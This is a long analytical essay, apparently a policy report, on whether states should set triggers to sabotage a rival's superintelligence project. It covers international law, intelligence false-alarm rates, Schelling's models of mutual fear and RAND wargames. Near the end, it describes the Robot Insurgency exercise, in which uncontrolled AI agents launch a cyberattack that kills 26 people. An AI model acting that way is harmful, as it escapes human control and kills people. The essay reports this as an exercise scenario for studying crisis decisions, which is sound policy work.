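This is plausible as a prediction but wrong as a description of current law. Governments that feel mortally threatened often stretch the law, and the Iran footnote shows an American lawyer already doing so for nuclear weapons. But "act of war" is a political phrase, and the test under the Charter is whether there has been an armed attack. A rival could pursue superintelligence for economic or scientific reasons and might never use it as a weapon.

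Rehman and colleagues are also right that the threat is coercive. It may be illegal too. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be. A government that published a red line and promised to bomb any data centre that crossed it could therefore violate the UN Charter before attacking anything. It could more easily defend threatening export controls or mild cyber disruption.

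American officials should be especially wary of the act-of-war argument, because any rule they adopt would apply to the United States too. Several American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and they are ahead of their Chinese competitors. If trying to build it counted as an act of war whenever a rival feared domination, China could claim the right to attack those companies first. Hendrycks and Khoja limit their claim to a state seeking sole control, but China would judge for itself whether the United States intended that.

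The mutual promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes would at least be consistent with the Charter.

### What Chinese law allows

China's public law has far fewer procedural limits, and no public rule resembles the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Under its constitution, the National People's Congress decides questions of war and peace. Its Standing Committee can declare a state of war between sessions if China suffers an armed attack or has to honour a defence treaty. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the armed forces.

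China's National Defence Law, revised in 2020, allows the state to mobilise the country when its sovereignty, security or "development interests" are threatened. Chinese leaders could easily decide that an American superintelligence threatened those interests, but this provision covers mobilisation, not an attack on another country. The Anti-Secession Law gives them standing authority to use force over Taiwan, but no public Chinese law gives them the same authority to use force against a foreign AI project.

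The rules for Chinese military and intelligence cyber operations are secret, so American planners can't learn from published law how quickly Beijing could order sabotage or whether anyone below Xi already has the authority to order it.

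## How often would a trigger fire on a false alarm?

A government that attacked a rival's AI project would be relying on intelligence that might be wrong. How often it would be wrong depends on how much its intelligence agencies can see of the rival's work and on how rare real breakthroughs are.

### What a foreign service can see

Besides chips, data centres, electricity use and released models, an intelligence service can watch a rival's researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Messages could reveal more than any of this, if the service can intercept them.

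Algorithms, unreleased models and the automation of research are much harder to see, partly because an experiment uses about as much electricity whether a person or an AI designed it. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the first Soviet atomic test was easier to detect because it left radioactive particles that aircraft could collect on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw other intelligence. The first superintelligence probably won't leave such a physical sample, and governments may take time to accept that it exists.

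The signs that are easiest to see also have ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What it might mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchases | Preparation for a recursion | A new national cloud service |
| A jump in electricity use | A huge training run | More customers using existing models |
| Researchers stop publishing | A secret breakthrough | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
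| A laboratory hires fewer researchers | AI is doing the research | Budget cuts |
| An intercepted boast about a new model | A real advance | A manager exaggerating to superiors |

### Arnold's four problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires states to monitor each other's AI projects more accurately than they can. He identifies four problems, starting with what to monitor. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious measures, but a state could also advance through better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data. If American analysts saw China stockpiling chips for a cloud service, they might mistake it for a surge towards superintelligence, and they might also miss a new architecture that mattered far more.

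Like Abecassis, Arnold worries that a breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to recognise it. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks expected a recursion to be slow and "discernible". But even a slow recursion inside a closed laboratory could look like ordinary work.

Decentralisation is another difficulty, because an intelligence service would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate because they have closer ties to the state, although many of them release their models openly. Decentralisation may matter less for a recursion than for AI research in general, because few developers have enough computing power to run thousands of AI researchers.

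Finally, watching a rival closely requires espionage, which can make the rivalry worse. A spy who learns how advanced a laboratory is may also learn how to catch up. The laboratory's government has good reason to respond with secrecy and disinformation, and Arnold expects it to understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any AI race, with or without MAIM. This is a good reason to improve monitoring under any strategy, since frightened states might consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it as a doctrine. But it is a poor defence of an automatic trigger, because a government that misreads a rival can change its mind when better evidence arrives, unless it has already committed to acting on the first report.

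### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost much less to develop than leading American models. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, wrote that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". It inferred that US intelligence agencies had not given a proper warning. That is plausible, though the agencies might have given a warning that nobody read.

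Monitoring hardware would not have helped much. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 chips, when American companies were already using clusters several times larger. Analysts looking at satellite photographs would have had no reason to single out DeepSeek.

Public releases would have been a much better guide. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and a detailed report on V3 in December. Someone who had tested the preview and read the report could have predicted R1 fairly well. The surprise is therefore weaker evidence about secret projects than it first appears, because a state hiding a recursion would not publish a preview.

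R1 could also have caused a false alarm. It came from a company that few officials had been watching, and it showed that China was closer behind than many of them thought. A trigger based on "an unexpected leap in Chinese AI" might well have fired, even though R1 was not an intelligence recursion and did not give China a decisive lead.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the replacement of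 their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

For some weeks or months, American companies and officials had known about an important AI discovery that the public had not. A rival would have had very little evidence of it. Testing a model's mathematics uses the same data centres as any other work, and outsiders could not examine the models because the companies had not released them. Only days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on lattice cryptography which showed that its models could do original work in the field. But the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to those papers, so a foreign analyst who read them would have been studying the wrong mathematics.

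A rival with a source inside one of the companies or the government might have learned more and still drawn the wrong conclusion. It would have found that two American companies and the US government secretly knew how to weaken encryption that protects the internet. That looks a lot like preparation for the highly sophisticated cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues list among dangerous capabilities. The companies say they were preparing to warn people and replace the vulnerable systems. It isn't publicly known whether any foreign service found out, or what it concluded.

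Even the public announcements were hard to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies issued a notice reporting no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

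### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival has a 1% chance of making a breakthrough each month. The intelligence service detects 90% of breakthroughs, and in a month without one it has a 2% chance of reporting one.

Over 1,000 such months, there would be about 10 breakthroughs, and the service would report 9 of them. In the other 990 months it would raise about 20 false alarms. Only 9 of its 29 alarms would be right:

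chance that an alarm is right = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

The service would also have about a 52% chance of raising at least one false alarm in three quiet years, since the chance of avoiding one for all 36 months is 0.98^36, or about 48%.

How often an alarm is false depends heavily on how likely a breakthrough was to begin with. An alarm would be right about 4% of the time if the monthly chance of a breakthrough were 0.1%, and about 70% of the time if it were 5%. Officials who accept the November forecasts should therefore take the same report more seriously in 2027 than they would have in 2024. But those forecasts mostly concern the leading American companies, so the US government should use a lower probability for China.

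A government could wait until two different indicators agreed, such as an intercepted message and an unexplained change in how a laboratory used its computers. If the indicators were independent and each had the error rates above, both would give a false alarm in only 0.04% of quiet months. The chance that an alarm was right would rise from 31% to about 95%, but the service would miss 19% of real breakthroughs instead of 10%.

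Independence is very hard to achieve. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same informant, or two analysts may start from the same mistaken belief. The next table shows what happens if the second indicator repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

| Evidence required | Breakthroughs detected | Chance of a false alarm in three years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
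| One indicator | 90% | 52% | 31% |
| Two independent indicators | 81% | 1% | 95% |
| Two, with 10% of false alarms shared | 81% | 7% | 80% |
| Two, with half of false alarms shared | 81% | 30% | 45% |

If both indicators came from a single source, the second would add nothing and the figure would return to 31%.

Deception can have the same effect. The Modern War Institute describes how Russian and Ukrainian forces use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment, so a good decoy fools several kinds of sensor at once. Similarly, a state that wanted its AI project to look weaker could release a mediocre model while its officials complained about a chip shortage on lines they knew were tapped. A company trying to impress its own government might instead make its project look stronger than it is.

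Arnold recommends tracking many more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy. This would give analysts a fuller picture, but it would help a trigger only if several indicators were needed to set it off. If any one were enough, adding indicators could make the trigger worse. With five independent indicators, each with the same error rates, at least one would give a false alarm in almost 10% of quiet months, and an alarm would be right less than 10% of the time.

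### How sure should a government be?

A 31% chance of being right may be enough for some responses and far too low for others. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, *C* the cost of acting when there is no breakthrough, and *L* the loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, while doing nothing risks an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is better if:

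*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a mistaken response would do as much harm as a missed breakthrough, the government should act only when the alarm is more likely right than wrong. If a missed breakthrough would do four times as much harm, the government should act when the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being right. In the invented example, an alarm with a 31% chance of being right would justify a response if a missed breakthrough would do more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a mistaken response.

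*C* is small for a demand for inspection but enormous for an attack on a nuclear power's laboratory, which could start a war.

A government could easily misuse the formula by making *L* enormous too. Arnold points out that leaders who think a missed breakthrough would end their country's independence may prefer the risks of attacking to those of waiting. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that the US had to respond to even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Acting at 1% makes sense only if the loss from doing nothing is at least 99 times the harm from acting by mistake. That ratio would be hard to defend when the mistake might be a war with China.

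*L* should also include only the loss that the response would prevent. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would do four times as much harm as a mistaken attack, but sabotage has only a 25% chance of stopping it. The preventable loss then equals *C*, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The 31% alarm therefore doesn't justify sabotage, although it would justify a response that was certain to work.

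The formula also leaves out the option to wait. If two more weeks of investigation might show that the alarm was false, and the response would still work afterwards, a government should usually wait even when *p* is above the threshold. There would often be time for this if the recursion lasted months.

### What earlier false warnings show

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the displays show attacking missiles again, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles displayed kept changing without a sensible pattern, and the sensors themselves showed no attack.

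On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few, and ground radars had detected no missiles. He reported a false alarm, a decision he later described as a 50-50 guess. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the warning.

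In all three cases, people caught the error because they had a little time and some evidence that contradicted the alarm. A mechanical trigger connected to the American displays in 1979 would have responded to a training exercise. The cases show the value of checking the original sensor data instead of a summary of it. They don't prove that people will always catch such errors, and the near misses with delegated nuclear weapons in 1962 suggest how much can depend on one tired officer.

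Iraq is a closer comparison for AI, because officials were judging a hidden programme over many months. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

The agencies had plenty of apparently separate evidence, but much of it depended on a shared assumption that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons. Analysts who believed this could treat a lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them well. The agencies' claims about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Agreement among foreign intelligence services added less than it seemed to, because many of them shared the assumption.

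Contrary evidence was available before the war. Specialists at the US Energy Department disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The war began less than two weeks later. American leaders had other reasons for wanting the war, so better analysis might not have prevented it. But extra time doesn't help much if officials explain away what they learn.

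An earlier missed alarm had made the mistake more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than American intelligence had thought, and analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. Officials embarrassed by DeepSeek-R1 could similarly overcorrect about China.

A government could guard against this by asking, before any alarm, what evidence would show that a suspected recursion was ordinary research. It could trace each report to its original source, so that officials would know whether two reports came from the same one. It could also give a separate team access to the raw intelligence and have it argue for the innocent explanation. All of this would delay the response, which an automatic trigger is meant to speed up.

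### The American task force

In the United States, the director of national intelligence is the official most responsible for telling the president about a foreign breakthrough, and also leads the new AI task force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to President Trump and his chief of staff. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the force's name is misleading. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton also wants to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

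Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that the task force has set up three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the reporting and response committee, which is responsible for the laboratories' warning system. Another committee covers critical infrastructure, and the third covers law enforcement and responsibility. The risk study will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Stan.

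Most of the task force's public work concerns the behaviour of American companies. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes its focus as using existing law to make them act responsibly. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set deadlines under their voluntary accord with the White House: 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no public information on how sure the task force would have to be of a Chinese breakthrough before recommending a response.

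Its access to American laboratories could still help test how reliable warnings about foreign ones are. Intelligence analysts could use the kinds of evidence they have about Chinese laboratories, such as electricity use, hiring and released models, to estimate how automated an American laboratory's research was. The laboratory could then tell them how accurate the estimate was. Repeating this every month would slowly replace invented error rates with measured ones. If analysts had 50 quiet months without a false alarm, their true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 6% a month. At that rate, with the other figures in the example unchanged, only about 13% of alarms would be right.

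## What happens when both rivals set triggers?

A false alarm is more dangerous if the rival has a trigger of its own. Each government then has to fear the other's mistakes as well as its intentions, and may strike first because it expects the other to do so, even if neither wants a conflict.

### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked when two such players would fight. In his example, a man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar believes this. Schelling saw the same problem in a gang under police pressure, whose members may kill each other for fear of informers.

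The problem arises only if a player who expects an attack does better by attacking first. Both players can still prefer peace to a successful attack. The invented payoffs below meet both conditions. They are for one of two rival governments, and the other's are the same.

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The government waits | 0 | −100 |
| The government strikes | −30 | −80 |

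Let *q* be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting costs 100*q* on average, and striking costs 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*). Striking is better if:

100*q* > 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*), or *q* > 60%

As with the threshold for acting on an alarm, the choice between striking and waiting depends only on the losses from the two possible mistakes, which are 30 for striking a rival who would have waited and an extra 20 for waiting while the rival strikes.

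| Payoffs | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 60% |
| Striking first costs 10 instead of 30 | 33% |
| Being struck costs 85 instead of 100 | 86% |

A cheap, deniable way to attack can therefore make both governments less safe, because each can justify attacking when it is less afraid of the other. Reducing the damage from an attack makes both safer, and a fairly small reduction helps a lot. In the last row, reducing the damage by 15 points lowers the loss from wrongly waiting from 20 to 5.

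Schelling's first model didn't support his suspicion that mutual fear would turn a small temptation to strike on each side into a large one. The model gave each player a known chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or unusual preferences. Suppose that chance is 40% for both governments in the example. Each can see that the danger is below 60%, and that the other can see this too, so both choose to wait. Worrying about the other's worry doesn't raise the risk, which stays at 40% on each side.

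If one government's chance rises to 61%, the other should strike. The first can foresee this and should strike as well, since losing 80 is better than losing 100. In this model, mutual fear either has no effect or makes an attack certain.

### When fear does spiral

Schelling found a spiral of fear only when the players responded to danger gradually, rather than at a calculated threshold. In his example, a nervous householder facing a burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened. This frightens the burglar, which frightens the householder further.

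A calm government can behave much the same way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. A government that feels more threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack to avoid missing a real one, which makes it more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. Its rival notices the extra danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

The spiral stops if the reactions are weak enough. Suppose each government has a 4% chance of striking by mistake even if it has nothing to fear from the other. For every percentage point of danger from its rival, it adds *s* points to its own chance of striking. If both react equally, they settle at:

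chance of a mistaken strike = 4% / (1 − *s*)

| Reaction to each point of danger (*s*) | Where each side's chance settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 80%, past the 60% threshold |
| 1 or more | It keeps rising |

If the two sides react differently, the spiral settles as long as the product of their reactions is less than 1, so one excitable government is tolerable if the other stays calm enough. With reactions of 1.5 and 0.4, for example, the excitable side settles at a 25% chance and the calm one at 14%. If the calm side's reaction rose to 0.7, the product would be 1.05 and the spiral would not settle.

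Even if the spiral settles, both sides end up worse off than if they had agreed to demand stronger evidence. Schelling calculated that two equally trustworthy players who had to use identical warning systems would do best with none. But such an agreement is hard to enforce, because neither side can see how long the other will wait to be sure. For example, a government could announce that its trigger required two independent indicators but secretly act on one.

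More practically, Schelling suggested that the richer side help pay to improve its opponent's warning system. In the AI case, a government that feared a rival's false alarm would have a selfish reason to let the rival inspect its laboratories, even if the rival offered nothing in return. Inspections would help the rival tell ordinary research from an intelligence recursion.

### What a trigger adds

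An automatic trigger gives the rival a reason for fear that no reassurance can remove. If the trigger has a chance *m* of misfiring during a crisis, the rival's danger can't fall below *m*, however peaceful the government's intentions. If there is also a separate chance *d* that the government will attack deliberately, the total is:

*q* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

The next table shows how much suspicion of a deliberate attack it would then take to make the rival strike first.

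| Chance that the trigger misfires | Suspicion needed if striking first costs 30 | Suspicion needed if striking first costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 56% | 26% |
| 30% | 43% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | None |

A trigger that relied on one fairly good indicator could easily fall in the bottom row, because such an indicator can have about an even chance of giving a false alarm within three years. In that row's last column, the rival would strike even if it were certain that the government wanted peace.

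These figures treat the crisis as a single decision. In a long standoff, a government that strikes early also avoids the risk of every later misfire. Suppose the rival's trigger has a 2% chance of misfiring each month, a misfire would mean a loss of 100, and a first strike would disable the trigger at a loss of 30. The expected loss from waiting *n* months is 100 × (1 − 0.98^*n*), which passes 30 after 18 months. If the trigger expired after six months, the expected loss from waiting would be only about 11. A permanent trigger therefore gives the other side a much stronger reason to strike first than a temporary one with the same error rate, provided the other side believes the expiry date.

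A government's defensive measures could also set off the other side's trigger. Suppose Washington received a false warning that China was about to sabotage an American laboratory. The laboratory might disconnect its computers from outside networks, copy its models to a secret site and stop its staff from talking to outsiders. An analyst in Beijing could mistake this for the start of a secret recursion. Officials order precautions much more readily than attacks, so such alerts might be fairly common. If there was a false alert in 10% of months, and one in five set off the Chinese trigger, the trigger's monthly risk of misfiring would rise by about 2 percentage points. If that risk was 2% to begin with, the chance of a mistaken attack within a year would rise from 22% to 38%.

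Hendrycks and Khoja seem aware of a related danger, because they advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory that expects sabotage within hours is unlikely to worry much about how a rival sees its defenses.

A third party could exploit the triggers too. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with studying how a mischievous outsider might provoke a war between two others through an act that either might have committed. For example, a criminal group or a smaller state could damage a Chinese training run and let Beijing blame Washington. A country that sets a trigger to retaliate for sabotage with sabotage needs a way to identify the culprit, or it may start a conflict with the wrong country.

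### Punishing a rival that hasn't cheated

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984. In their model, the firms in a cartel agree to produce less to keep prices high. No firm can see what the others produce, but they all see the market price. A low price might mean that a firm cheated by producing more, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore follow a trigger rule. If the price falls below a set level, they all produce more for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the agreement.

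If the rule works, nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to start the price war anyway, because a firm that expected the others to excuse a low price would have a reason to cheat next time.

Suppose two governments agree not to start a recursion, and a secret violation would be worth 5 to the cheat. An intelligence signal appears in 90% of months with a violation and 2% of months without one. To deter cheating, the penalty must satisfy:

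(0.90 − 0.02) × penalty > 5

A penalty of 5.7 is enough to deter cheating, and an innocent government loses about 0.1 a month on average to mistaken penalties. If the signal instead appears in 30% of months with a violation and 20% of months without one, the penalty has to exceed 50. An innocent government then loses about 10 a month on average, twice what it would have gained by cheating. A poor signal makes mistaken penalties more frequent and more severe. Using such a signal makes sense only if the violations it helps prevent would do more harm than the mistaken penalties.

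The comparison also suggests that export restrictions could suit a trigger better than sabotage. A cartel's price war ends on schedule, and the firms go back to cooperating. Export restrictions could work similarly, but a victim of sabotage would know that it was innocent and might retaliate instead of waiting for the punishment to end. Officials would also find it hard to act on the cartel's logic, because they would have to attack a nuclear power after an alarm that they believed was probably false, just to keep the next threat believable.

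### Do AI rivals really prefer peace?

In Schelling's model, each player would leave the other alone if it were sure the other would do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of models RAND published in June, starts from a harsher assumption. Its first model treats the United States and China as players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the model the two countries sabotage each other.

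The payoffs in the burglar example turn into a prisoner's dilemma if striking first is worth +10 instead of −30. A government then does better by striking even if it is sure that the rival will wait, so reassurance can't solve the problem.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by giving them future benefits to protect. Finally, Root adds growing dangers that both countries share, such as AI misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

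*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, gives slightly more reason to hope that repeated interaction helps rivals cooperate. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic version assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way, so it is more useful for understanding why countries race than how they might misread each other.

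The appeal of sabotaging a peaceful rival depends mostly on what leaders think that rival could do with advanced AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considered three ways the race might lead to preventive war. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

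This argument reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the country that is behind sabotages the leader. If it is right, an American trigger aimed at a Chinese laboratory that was catching up could be more dangerous than a Chinese trigger aimed at the leading American laboratory, because the United States might have better means of attack and an advantage it was desperate to keep.

The RAND study also finds that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect that the first country will gain a decisive, rapid and lasting advantage. The newsletter Import AI points out that this puts government advisers in an awkward position, because officials need to know how powerful AI might become, but convincing them could make an attack more likely.

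### Fearon's case against panic

The political scientist James Fearon thinks such expectations are probably wrong. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that a country with advanced AI would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation realistically. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not stop bombs smuggled into a city.

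Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that fell behind in AI could rely on its nuclear weapons in the same way. It would have less to lose by waiting, and so less reason to strike first.

Fearon still sees a danger in "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war", which he considers more likely than a planned nuclear first strike. AI could increase that danger if it made a first strike look more promising, even if the strike would fail. Two other contributors, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, also warn that a state might attack because it wrongly believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear forces. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing about what AI could do than about what a frightened leader would believe. It would reassure a rival's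 leaders only if they accepted it before a crisis.

### The hair-trigger warning and the reply

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in 2025 that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither government would know exactly when the other's research had become intolerable, so each would watch the other with something close to paranoia. The danger they describe resembles Schelling's warning-system model, with uncertain intelligence about research in place of uncertain radar signals.

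In a later essay, Mazarr explains why he expects less panic without such a doctrine. He thinks superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment will give one side total control. He also writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. That may have been true when he wrote, but a rapid run of AI breakthroughs could change their minds.

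Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes the fear, which is also their answer to complaints about poor visibility. In their example, Russia has a weak AI industry and might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They expect a published escalation ladder to make this fear less dangerous by replacing "unstructured preemption" with steps that both sides understand.

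A ladder could also make a mistake much less damaging. Suppose both sides expected only mild sabotage, so that a side would lose 10 by striking first, 30 by being struck and 25 if both struck. The threshold for striking would be 67%, only a little above the original 60%, but the worst outcome would be a loss of 30 instead of 100. In this example, the ladder does more to limit the damage than to prevent the attack, and it helps only if the conflict stays on the lower rungs.

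Attaching an automatic trigger to the ladder would work against this by adding a chance of misfiring that the ladder alone doesn't have.

### Why data centres are different from missiles

In a nuclear crisis, a government may fear that waiting will mean losing the weapons it needs to retaliate. For this reason, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that would not have to "go off like a match" when the warning lights started flashing.

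An attack on data centres can leave the victim able to retaliate. If China disabled an American AI project, the United States would still have its nuclear submarines, its conventional forces and most of its cyber weapons. It would have much less reason to strike first out of fear, because it could wait for proof and respond afterwards. In the worked example, if being struck were no worse than a mutual exchange, the threshold would rise to 100%, and fear alone would never justify a first strike. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation, which would make striking first less attractive.

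Mazarr makes a related criticism of the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM's main threat is a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and say MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. But a government deciding whether to carry out the threat would still have to consider retaliation. Resilient AI systems, which Frelinger and Mueller favour, would further weaken the motive for a first strike by reducing what it could destroy.

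The difference from nuclear weapons is smaller if the goal is to win the AI race. A country that lost six months of AI research could bomb the attacker's data centres in return, but it might not recover its lead. If both countries expected that whichever reached superintelligence first would dominate the other, each could still want to strike before its own project was hit. *Against racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible when a rival can't credibly promise not to use AI for domination.

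The difference would also shrink if armed forces used the same data centres as AI researchers to analyse warnings or direct weapons. An attack meant to stop AI research might then blind part of the victim's military, and the victim could take it for the start of a larger war.

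## What do exercises show about officials facing such a crisis?

Formal models of mutual fear have to assume how leaders react to danger. Tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials and talk through an invented crisis, offer some evidence about how people might react. Players have often disagreed about what had happened, what it meant and how long they had to respond. But no published exercise appears to have compared pre-delegated decisions with ordinary ones, so the evidence on pre-delegation is indirect.

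### Two Moonshots

The exercises that most closely resemble a rival's AI breakthrough are in RAND's Day After AGI series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which 10 to 16 players act as the president's senior national security advisers and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis for two hours, over two turns, without preparing beforehand. Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. One scenario, Cyber Surprise, gives China an AI-enabled advantage in hacking. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

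RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times and described the results in a companion report with the same title (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the first turn, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

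Players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They also debated what the United States would lose if China made the breakthrough first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

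The players all had the same reports but disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. Their urgency therefore came from their own beliefs as well as from the scenario. A government that delegated its decision in advance would have to settle this disagreement first, or its response would depend on whether the official holding the authority believed in a first-mover advantage.

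Many of the measures players discussed would have sped up American AI. Players often suggested investing in it and relaxing energy rules, and some raised giving laboratories access to classified data. These steps are much milder than sabotage, but a Chinese analyst could easily take them for the start of an American crash programme.

### When the culprit is unknown

Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times from spring 2025, began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. In the scenario, the attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need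 China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive.

A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. An automatic trigger that attributed it to China in the first turn would have attacked the country whose help they now needed most urgently. RAND's designers wrote that twist and had chosen to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise shows how damaging such a mistake could be, but not how likely it is.

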